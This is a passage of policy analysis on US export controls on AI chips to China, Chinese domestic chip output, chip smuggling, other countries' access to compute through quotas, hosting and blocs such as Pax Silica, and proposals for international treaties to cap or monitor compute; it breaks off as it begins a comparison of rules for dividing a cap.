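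At talks in Geneva and London that spring and summer, the United States lifted several export controls, including one on chip design software, and China allowed more sales of rare earths. American officials insisted that the H20 was not up for discussion. In July 2025 they allowed sales of the chip to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Hawkins 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. AP's *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue* quotes the Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, who objected that export controls should rest on "genuine security considerations".

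The same thing happened with the Affiliates Rule, which BIS introduced on 29 September 2025. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive certain goods without a licence. Before the rule, these restrictions did not apply to subsidiaries unless the list named them. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company that listed organisations own by half or more. It adds their stakes together, so a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another would count, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). In October, Beijing broadened its controls on rare earths.

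Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). China also suspended its minerals ban. The Affiliates Rule was due to return on 9 November 2026. That September, the two governments agreed to extend the truce until 10 January 2027, and BIS extended the suspension to the same date, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026).

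Bargaining of this kind can both restrain the cycle and intensify it. Each government has a reason to hold back because it needs something from the other. But a government that expects to negotiate also has a reason to introduce restrictions that it can later give up. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) finds that the United States increasingly used export controls in 2025 and early 2026 as a tool of foreign policy rather than mainly for national security. If Beijing sees the controls this way, it has reason to trust an American promise about chips only as much as it trusts the wider deal that includes it.

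### What happened to the H200s

Trump's decision of December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 loosened the controls more than any earlier change. Reports about the result seem to contradict one another. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures showing nearly 900,000 approved chips, while a senior official told Congress that hardly any had left. Both statements can be true, because the figures describe different stages of the same process:

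| Stage | AI chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies ask BIS for permission to sell | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approves | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Chips wait in Hong Kong for Chinese approval | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Chips reach Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 each for several firms | By November 2026 |

The first two rows include AMD's MI325X and use the committee's data, as reported in Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The other rows cover only the H200 and use information from Reuters' unnamed sources, as reported in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

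A licence allows a sale but does not guarantee it, and the committee's own list marks some approved orders as "not shipped". Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that by May 2026 about ten Chinese firms had permission to buy H200s but none had received any. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". He spoke after the period the licence data cover but before most of the deliveries.

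By August, China was causing the delay. Beijing began to admit H200s case by case, but it required each company to keep most of its allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Nvidia's accounts show that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. At $27,000 each, the price Nvidia reportedly offered Chinese buyers, that would pay for about 89,000 H200s. That number is roughly consistent with several firms receiving 10,000 each and keeping other chips abroad, but it is far below the 600,000 reportedly in Hong Kong. Unless the Hong Kong figure is too high, Nvidia had probably not recorded a sale for most of the chips there.

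Legal trade had most likely brought tens of thousands of H200s into mainland China by November 2026, perhaps a twentieth of the number BIS had approved. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China but gave no reason.

### How many AI chips China makes

Beijing's refusal is surprising because China makes few AI chips of its own. McGuire collects several estimates for 2025. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked the HBM to complete more. Memory limited output elsewhere too, but much of China's shortage resulted from the American controls of December 2024.

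Chinese chips are also weaker. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines and is stuck at 7 nm, a process Nvidia last used for the A100. Researchers at DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. In late 2025 the best American chip had about five times the TPP of the best Huawei chip, and the two companies' published plans imply a ratio of seventeen by late 2027. Huawei does not plan to release a chip that surpasses the H200 until the last quarter of 2027.

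Based on these figures, McGuire's middle forecast is that Huawei will make one million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027. Those chips would provide less than 3% of the computing power that Nvidia produces in 2026, and 1% in 2027. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips, the shares would rise only to 4% and 2%.

These December 2025 forecasts cover only Huawei, and newer figures suggest that China is doing somewhat better. 何 estimates that China took about 10% of the world's new AI compute in the first half of 2026. That is hard to explain if its factories produced so little, since almost no H200s had arrived by then. Other Chinese chipmakers and smuggling may each account for part of the difference. AFP reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, and that DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei's. Chinese developers had until recently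 preferred Nvidia chips for training, so this is progress in chip quality, although it is little evidence of how many chips China makes.

In McGuire's middle case, a million Huawei chips that each perform 60% as well as an H100 would do the work of 600,000 H100s. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100 and more memory, so the H200s waiting in Hong Kong would match the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

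### Why Beijing turned down scarce chips

Chinese companies wanted more compute and ordered more than two million H200s. They do not have to consider how their purchases affect Huawei, but the government does, because each order that goes to Nvidia leaves Chinese chipmakers with less money for new plants, and each program written for Nvidia's chips makes it harder to switch to Chinese ones later.

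An invented example shows when a government might refuse imported chips. Suppose Chinese factories make 100 units of compute this year. If Beijing bans imports, their output doubles every year. If it allows imports, China receives another 300 units a year, but its own output grows by only 50% a year because the factories have fewer customers. After four years, China has accumulated 1,500 units with the ban and about 2,010 without it. After five years, the totals are 3,100 and about 2,820. A patient government might therefore choose the ban, but not one that thinks the next three years will decide everything.

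In this example, output grows faster because the factories have more customers, but Huawei's factories seem to have been short of memory and machines, not customers. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, banning H200s does not increase its sales, and China loses compute for little in return. The ban might still help in the long run by persuading developers to write software for Chinese chips and investors to pay for new plants.

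Beijing also has good reason to doubt that American supply will last. Washington allowed H20 sales, blocked them and allowed them again within a few months. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some Americans support chip sales because they could make Chinese firms more dependent on American ones, and that prospect gives Beijing a reason to refuse the chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes the import restrictions to a wish to reduce dependence on American technology.

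McGuire thought instead that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Washington's offer of the H200 a few months later is consistent with this. But Beijing then held up the H200 as well, so a negotiating tactic explains both decisions only if Beijing was waiting for Blackwell chips.

The condition that James describes suggests another reason for Beijing to refuse imports. Chinese companies could use H200s in data centres abroad, where they could also rent newer chips, while Beijing reserved most of the mainland market for Chinese manufacturers. As long as foreign data centres were available, refusing imports deprived Chinese companies of much less compute than it seemed to. The refusal would therefore deprive them of more after November 2026, when the United States restricted their access to those data centres. This explanation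 will look right if Beijing now lets the chips in Hong Kong enter the mainland. If it keeps them out while Chinese developers run short of compute, it probably values independence more than compute.

### The scale of diversion

Far more American chips seem to have reached China through smuggling than through the H200 licences. The periods differ, but the low end of Epoch AI's range for compute smuggled through 2025 is 290,000 H100-equivalents, several times the number of licensed H200s in the mainland by November 2026, which was perhaps in the tens of thousands.

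Enforcement cases make Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 chips believable. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. If all of it was AI hardware at $35,000 per chip, the cost at Colossus, it would amount to about 70,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the estimate. The charges are unproven and concern only one alleged network. Reuters reports that American authorities spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had diverted chips. In November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist.

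The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a newer kind of evidence. Researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, but Chinese companies could legally rent the chips abroad at the time. The patterns don't show where the chips were or who owned them, so the finding supports the view that Chinese firms had access to Blackwells but doesn't support any particular estimate of smuggling.

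### The rule of November 2026

The United States closed the gap for rented compute with the interim rule of 16 November 2026, which BIS published three days later. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Earlier controls applied when chips moved to a new place or owner. The new rule can also apply because of who uses them.

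A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Dividing by the TPP of each chip gives the threshold in chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333 B200s

The threshold is less than half a per cent of the number of chips in Colossus, so the rule covers any data centre that rents Chinese firms enough compute for a large training run. Linked data centres count as one. The rule does not cover smaller customers, and it exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, if the companies file certain information with BIS.

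Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes presumed knowledge, so if a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers, BIS treats the supplier as knowing that a licence is necessary. The rule also applies to chips already in place. A foreign data centre that later starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese firms needs authorisation, according to National Law Review (2026), and those already doing so have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

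The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This brings the number of countries to which such exports need a licence to about 45. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments every month. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to accept advanced designs from Chinese companies on the designer's own assurance that they are not AI chips, which should make it harder for anyone to repeat what Huawei did with TSMC. It formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, along with that rule's country tiers and controls on exporting model weights.

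Nobody can yet say how strict the rule will be, because BIS will judge applications case by case and has not explained how. It could approve most of them or almost none. This discretion also makes the rule easy to bargain over, since the administration can relax it without changing its text.

Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China". Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the rule and American efforts to stop Chinese firms copying American models amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Firms that only build applications on existing models have noticed little effect, according to Jia Zijian, who runs one. The effects have also spread beyond data centres. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended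 some shipments to Chinese customers.

Beijing's response has been restrained so far. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule violated understandings between Trump and Xi. But on 24 November, five days after the two leaders met in Shenzhen, the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on exports for American military use, so it can resume the pressure quickly.

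NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing wants to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and would wreck the truce if it restricted rare earths again. If she is right, China, the side with fewer chips, has the stronger motive to end the cycle, even though it can retaliate powerfully. China's patience may depend on what happens between 10 January, when the truce expires, and the February deadline for data centres.

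### A preserved lead or a faster rival

Defenders argue that the controls preserve the one clear advantage the United States has over China. McGuire considers China equal or superior in data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity, and behind only in computing hardware. The compute used to train the most advanced models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country whose chip production grows more slowly falls further behind. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to compute is its biggest constraint. McGuire estimated that if China imported three million H200s in 2026, it would gain more AI compute than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

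Critics reply that the controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent. Huang has called them a failure that helped Huawei become Nvidia's main Chinese rival. The Cairo Review points to DeepSeek's models and to Huawei's efforts to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. It also argues that the controls have cost the semiconductor industry hundreds of billions of dollars and blocked progress towards an international system for AI safety.

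The critics' cost figure seems high for AI chips during a shortage. When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can usually sell the chips it is barred from selling to China to other buyers. Its clearest loss, which it put at $5.5 billion, came from the restriction on the H20, a chip it had designed for China and could not easily sell elsewhere. Makers of chipmaking equipment face a longer-term risk, because Chinese plants that cannot buy their machines may finance Chinese competitors for decades.

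Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency is harder to settle. The Congressional Research Service notes that China already had policies to reduce its reliance on foreign technology. Some of Huawei's growth would therefore have happened anyway, and Beijing's refusal of American chips explains some of the rest. Critics who say the controls speed up self-sufficiency need to show that Chinese output would have grown more slowly without them, not only that it has grown.

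McGuire's forecasts allow a partial test. If the total computing power of Huawei's 2027 output stays near 1–2% of Nvidia's, the controls on machines and memory are working. If it reaches 10% or more, with Chinese-made HBM, they are not. The timing of Chinese investment would help to identify the cause. If investment rises soon after each new American control and slows when Washington relaxes one, that would support the critics. Steady growth in both cases would suggest that Chinese policy matters more than American policy.

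The lead in models needs a separate test, because a country can have much less compute and still be only months behind. The November rule may provide one. If the time Chinese developers need to match the best American models grows during 2027, the compute they rented abroad was important, and defenders of the controls have a strong case. If that time stays the same, either compute matters less than the defenders claim or Chinese chips have replaced the rented compute. The test is imperfect because American companies are also making their models harder to copy, which could widen the gap on its own. Comparing Chinese developers that relied heavily on foreign data centres with those that did not would help separate the two causes.

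The critics' argument about trust is overstated if it means that controls make all cooperation impossible. Earlier meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, three days after the United States announced the new rule, included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. But governments can share warnings about accidents without trusting each other much. It is much less clear whether they would let each other inspect data centres while one of them is restricting the other's chips, and no agreement between them has yet tested this.

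## How other countries compete for a share of the chips

Most countries neither make AI chips nor control the firms that do. A company in such a country needs Nvidia or one of its few competitors to accept its order, and often needs an American licence as well. It can get one and still be refused the other. In late November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers not to deliver to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the new American rule, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. The rule requires licences for those sales but does not ban them, so if the report is right, Nvidia's caution halted deliveries that the government had not banned. Singapore's deputy prime minister said his government had not confirmed the report, according to The Business Times' *Singapore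 has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*.

Officials in these countries know their position is weak. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that Brazilian officials acknowledged that American control over chip production and supply gives Washington great influence over who can buy chips. The same officials no longer worried about a worldwide shortage, which is hard to reconcile with suppliers having sold out years ahead. A Brazilian firm that gets its licence will still have to wait behind customers who ordered earlier.

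### The quotas of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule is the only attempt so far to give countries explicit quotas of AI chips. McGuire, the former official who forecast Huawei's output, says in Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* that its main goal was to keep as much of the world's compute as possible in "data centers that we trust". The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The 18 in the first tier, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could import chips with few restrictions. Those in the third tier, which were China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, could expect almost none. The second tier covered everyone else, well over 100 countries, and capped their imports.

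The standard cap was 790 million TPP per country for the three years from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 50,000 H100s or H200s

790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 22,000 B200s

The rule set caps in computing power, so the same cap covered fewer chips as chips became more powerful. The caps also did not depend on population, so India had the same cap as Malta. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States.

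The exceptions allowed more chips than the caps did. Each buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without those chips counting toward the caps. An American cloud company with a general approval could place up to 7% of its AI compute in any one second-tier country if it kept at least three quarters of the total in the first tier. A company based in the second tier could apply for its own approval, with a ceiling of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. The standard cap would therefore have limited mainly local firms without such an approval.

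States in the second tier objected to their ranking as much as to the limits on chips. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the second tier, including Poland and Portugal, although goods are supposed to move freely within the EU's single market. The European Commission said on the day of the announcement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Microsoft warned that second-tier customers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

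Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave up enforcing it before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Trump administration withdrew one planned replacement in March 2026, and investors had to guess what would follow. Kevin Wolf, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, told Tom's Hardware that a company could decide to build a data centre in a country that is embargoed a month later.

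The quotas were crude, but under them a government at least knew how many chips it could count on. All five countries that came under the November 2026 licence requirement had been in the second tier. They now have neither a cap nor a guaranteed amount, and the Commerce Department can add more countries to the list, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

### Buying access through alignment

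The Gulf states have offered Washington money and political alignment in return for chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, or their equivalent. If a GB300 is at least as powerful as a B200, each authorisation covered about 1.26 billion TPP, which is 1.6 times what the standard cap would have allowed a whole country over three years.

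In a May 2025 agreement, the Emirates also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. This suits a US government concerned with how much compute it has relative to other countries, since each addition to Emirati compute should come with an equal addition to American compute. But the agreement doesn't increase the supply of chips, so other buyers have to wait longer for theirs.

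Despite the arrangement, the November 2026 rule introduced an American licence requirement for the Emirates too, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Alignment with the United States has also made Gulf data centres a target. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note.

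### Hosting other companies' data centres

Malaysia attracted chips through light regulation. It does not require a licence to import them, and its data centres do not have to disclose their final customers. Industry sources cited in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That is more than twice the power of Colossus in early 2025, though some of it runs ordinary cloud services. IFP expected about 75% of China's overseas AI compute to be in Southeast Asia by the end of 2026.

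Hosting data centres attracts investment and gives a government some power. Data-centre and cloud projects made up 123.5 billion of the 350.4 billion ringgit of investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a host can tax the operators, impose rules on them and require local partners. They compare a country or bloc that hosts a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure to a member of OPEC, the oil producers' group, because losing even a single-digit share would hurt others if the host could credibly take it offline.

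Comparing countries that host data centers to oil states overstates the hosts' leverage. An oil state owns its wells for decades, but data center operators replace their servers every three to six years, and a host that cut off its customers could expect no new chips.

In 2025, Nvidia recorded 22% of its global chip revenue in Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

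### Building public compute

The European Union has promised up to five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 AI chips each. At Colossus's price of $35,000 per chip, the hardware for all five would cost about $17.5 billion. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, the month OpenAI's site at Abilene took delivery of its first chips. By December, Abilene had as many chips as one of the planned gigafactories. In June 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the Commission had not yet issued its formal call for proposals, and nobody had started building a gigafactory.

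Other governments try to attract private data centres instead. India offers foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could save a 100-megawatt data centre using Blackwell chips more than half a billion dollars. The United Kingdom's AI Growth Zones are supposed to bring grid connections forward by up to five years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer the British approach, because data centres are profitable enough without public money once they have power.

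The subsidies may also fail because other countries can match them. While the supply of chips is fixed, a subsidy can bring more chips to India only by taking them from other countries. If another government responds with its own subsidy, the chips may end up where they would have gone anyway, and taxpayers in both countries will have paid chip companies and cloud operators without getting more chips.

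### Turning to Chinese suppliers

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend hardware by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement the next day without explanation. A week earlier, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, as Mondaq reports. It is not known whether the warning caused the withdrawal, but it gave any government that also wanted Nvidia chips a good reason to be careful about using Huawei's.

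Huawei also makes too few chips to satisfy even Chinese companies. McGuire told Tom's Hardware that for other countries the alternative to American AI chips was "no AI chips". Threatening to buy from China is therefore more useful than planning to do it, at least until Huawei can export in quantity. The threat can also backfire. Huawei's cloud business in Brazil was one of the reasons the American government gave for putting Brazil on its list, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026).

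### How five governments reacted in November 2026

None of the five governments on the list had retaliated by early December. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, gave the bluntest explanation, saying in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* that anyone who wants an American chip has "to comply with the US rules and regulations". His ministry planned to pass the requirements on to all 117 approved data-centre projects. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, calculated that in the worst case the rule would reduce growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, a modest loss for an economy growing at about 5% a year.

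Thailand emphasised supply more than compliance. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised action against data centres that re-export chips, but warned that new projects without American approval might never be finished. Thailand's investment board had earlier called it "essential that we maintain neutrality" between the United States and China, according to The Nation's *Thailand Crackdown*.

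Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called her country both a friend of the United States and nonaligned (*RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). She later asked data centres to find out who their customers are and how those customers use the computing power (*AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah*, 2026).

Brazil came closest to resisting. Its government set up a task force under two ministers, and officials did not rule out contesting the rule. A Brazilian software association objected to the exemption for American companies, because a Brazilian competitor of Amazon or Microsoft has to apply for each purchase and wait. The association's complaint concerns which companies will own Brazil's data centres and has little to do with China.

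Singapore offered the most, with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong saying the government could facilitate American checks on how companies there use their chips. It had done so in June 2025, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed. Wong added that Singapore was "not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries", according to The Standard's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026). This position lets a small state accept foreign inspectors without formally agreeing to enforce another country's rules.

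Singapore and Malaysia both complained that Washington gave them too little information. Singapore's authorities said they had received little help from their American counterparts in the Megaspeed investigation. In Malaysia, Johari told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. This matters for any agreement to monitor compute, because following a chip from factory to user requires data from both sides. A host government can enter a building and count the machines, but Nvidia, the server makers and BIS hold the sales records.

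### The compute coalition and Pax Silica

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy propose replacing this one-sided dependence with a "compute coalition", a loose network of democracies that would build and govern AI infrastructure together. They base the case partly on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the model, a one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. A doubling of electricity prices would cost it less. Projects take about 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany.

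Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States needs partners because its grid is strained and local opposition to data centres is growing. They don't want the United States to rely on Gulf autocracies with close ties to China. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, Australia solar power and Europe capital, and in return these partners would get investment and a say in the rules. All the countries would fast-track one another's projects, research safety together and adopt common standards for reporting incidents.

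The proposal is strongest if electricity limits AI, since the members can then add to total computing power. If chips are the limit, as they seem to be in late 2026, a faster grid connection in Germany only changes where chips go. The United States would then have to accept one fewer chip in Texas for each one installed in Frankfurt. President Trump appears to want the reverse. On 20 November he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026).

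Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, is the closest thing to a coalition in practice. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*. Membership has since grown to 24, and Singapore and the Philippines are the only signatories from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Taiwan takes part but has not signed, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

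The declaration is not binding. It encourages members to work together on minerals, chips, data centres and energy, but does not guarantee any of them a quantity of chips. On 15 November 2026 ten participants, now including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a second declaration and agreed to set up working groups, one of them on supply-chain cooperation. The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits the signatories to protecting sensitive technology together.

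### Whether a bloc lowers rivalry

A bloc can lower rivalry among its members if they count one another's chips as their own. According to Epoch AI, 72% of recent compute is in the United States and 10% is in China. If American allies have another 12%, the bloc has 8.4 times as much compute as China. If American companies then move 5 percentage points of the total to allied countries, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 7.2 to 6.7, but the bloc's ratio stays the same. An American government that counts only the chips in its own country will resist the move, but it has no reason to if it also counts its allies' chips.

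In November 2026, American chip restrictions depended more on whether a company was American-owned than on whether its country belonged to Pax Silica. American-owned companies are exempt from the licence requirement in all five listed countries. Signatories of the new Pax Silica declaration were not spared. The day after the declaration, the United States announced the licence requirement for Singapore, which had just signed it. The same rule introduced a requirement for the Emirates and excluded chip designers based in Israel from one of the two categories of designer whose chips factories can transfer without a special licence. Both countries had also signed the declaration. Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, said he wanted Singapore "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as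 setting the standard for AI data centres*, although another department had listed the country as a risk.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a clear lead for democracies would make AI safer, because a close race pushes developers to cut corners. That may be true of the leaders, but the stated aim is "a shift in relative progress", and China by definition loses if the shift succeeds. The Chinese government has as much reason to resist a democratic bloc as to resist the United States alone, and it has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

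On the evidence so far, the bloc has shifted much of the rivalry to countries at its edge. Japan and Australia gain reassurance, while Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, which do business with both sides, face licences, inspections and questions about their customers. A bloc could still reduce the rivalry over the chips themselves if its members paid for factories that would not otherwise be built. Pax Silica's working groups might lead to that, but a new memory plant would take years to ease shortages.

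### Sharing compute with poorer countries

Poor countries have little to offer in any of these bargains. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed a global fund for AI that would, among other things, give them access to shared computing power. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted that September, UN members asked for voluntary ways to finance such help. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a fund.

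Even if the fund raised the full amount and spent it all on hardware, it would buy about 86,000 chips at $35,000 each. That is less than half of what Colossus alone had in March 2025, and dozens of countries would have to share them. The fund would also have to pay for training and data, so it would buy fewer chips than that. Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, did start with $400 million in commitments. That would buy about 11,000 chips, but the partnership also pays for public datasets and open-source tools.

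The shortage makes generosity expensive. A donor that lends 1,000 B300s for a year, at the November 2026 rent of $7.19 an hour, gives up:

1,000 × $7.19 × 8,760 hours ≈ $63 million

If chips were plentiful, some would sit idle, and lending those would cost little more than the electricity to run them. Older chips cost less to give away in principle, but in 2025 cloud companies could still rent out every H200 they had.

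Rivalry between states explains much less of donors' reluctance to give chips to poorer countries. The American and Chinese governments don't worry about Malawi's computing power, so k, the weight a government gives to falling behind, should be close to zero. A donor may still worry that the chips will be resold to its rival, but it can prevent this by keeping them at home and giving researchers remote access, which it can revoke. The market claim therefore explains donors' reluctance better than the political claim does. Neither explains it fully, since rich countries also give sparingly when goods are plentiful.

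## Why agreements to limit or share compute are hard to reach

Lending chips to a poor country costs the donor money but does not threaten its security. A compute agreement between the United States and China would be much harder for both, because each would have to accept a limit on hardware it considers vital, show a rival what it owns, and rely on promises that no court can enforce. Researchers have still drafted several such agreements, including one written out article by article.

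### What the proposals would require

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state unless a new International AI Agency had found that it complied with the agency's safety and security rules. A state that later complied could buy chips again. The agreement would not cap a country's total compute, but members could not use their chips for training runs that are too risky.

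Belfield proposes a four-phase plan that builds on the existing export controls. Six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would first notify a registry when they transferred individually numbered chips. Each holder would then be responsible for any chips that went missing while it held them, with random audits as a check. Later chips would contain features for checking their location or blocking unauthorised use. In the final phase, members of the proposed agency would withhold chips from non-member states.

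*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far better than people at every intellectual task. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think superintelligence could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations in total) and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover models of a size that companies had already built by 2025. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored site. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council in charge, each with a veto. The halt could last for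 decades.

Even people who favour a compute cap disagree widely about where to set it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, four of which give a number for the largest permitted training run. These limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Two of the four also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

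Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and the large Western AI companies jointly build huge clusters and train the most advanced models there, much as several countries share the cost of the F-35 fighter. He ranks this joint project above private and purely national ones on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. He rules out a joint project with China as "neither feasible nor desirable", because AI has military uses and the risk of espionage is high.

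Allies that pooled their compute would still argue over chips. Belfield thinks a leading training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents by 2030, more than the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide in its 2026 report. The world should have many more by 2030, but as long as chips are scarce, each ally would be contributing chips that its own companies want.

### Dividing a cap

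Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, divided as in the most widely quoted estimate, with 75 in the United States, 15 in China and 10 everywhere else. Four simple rules would give these results:

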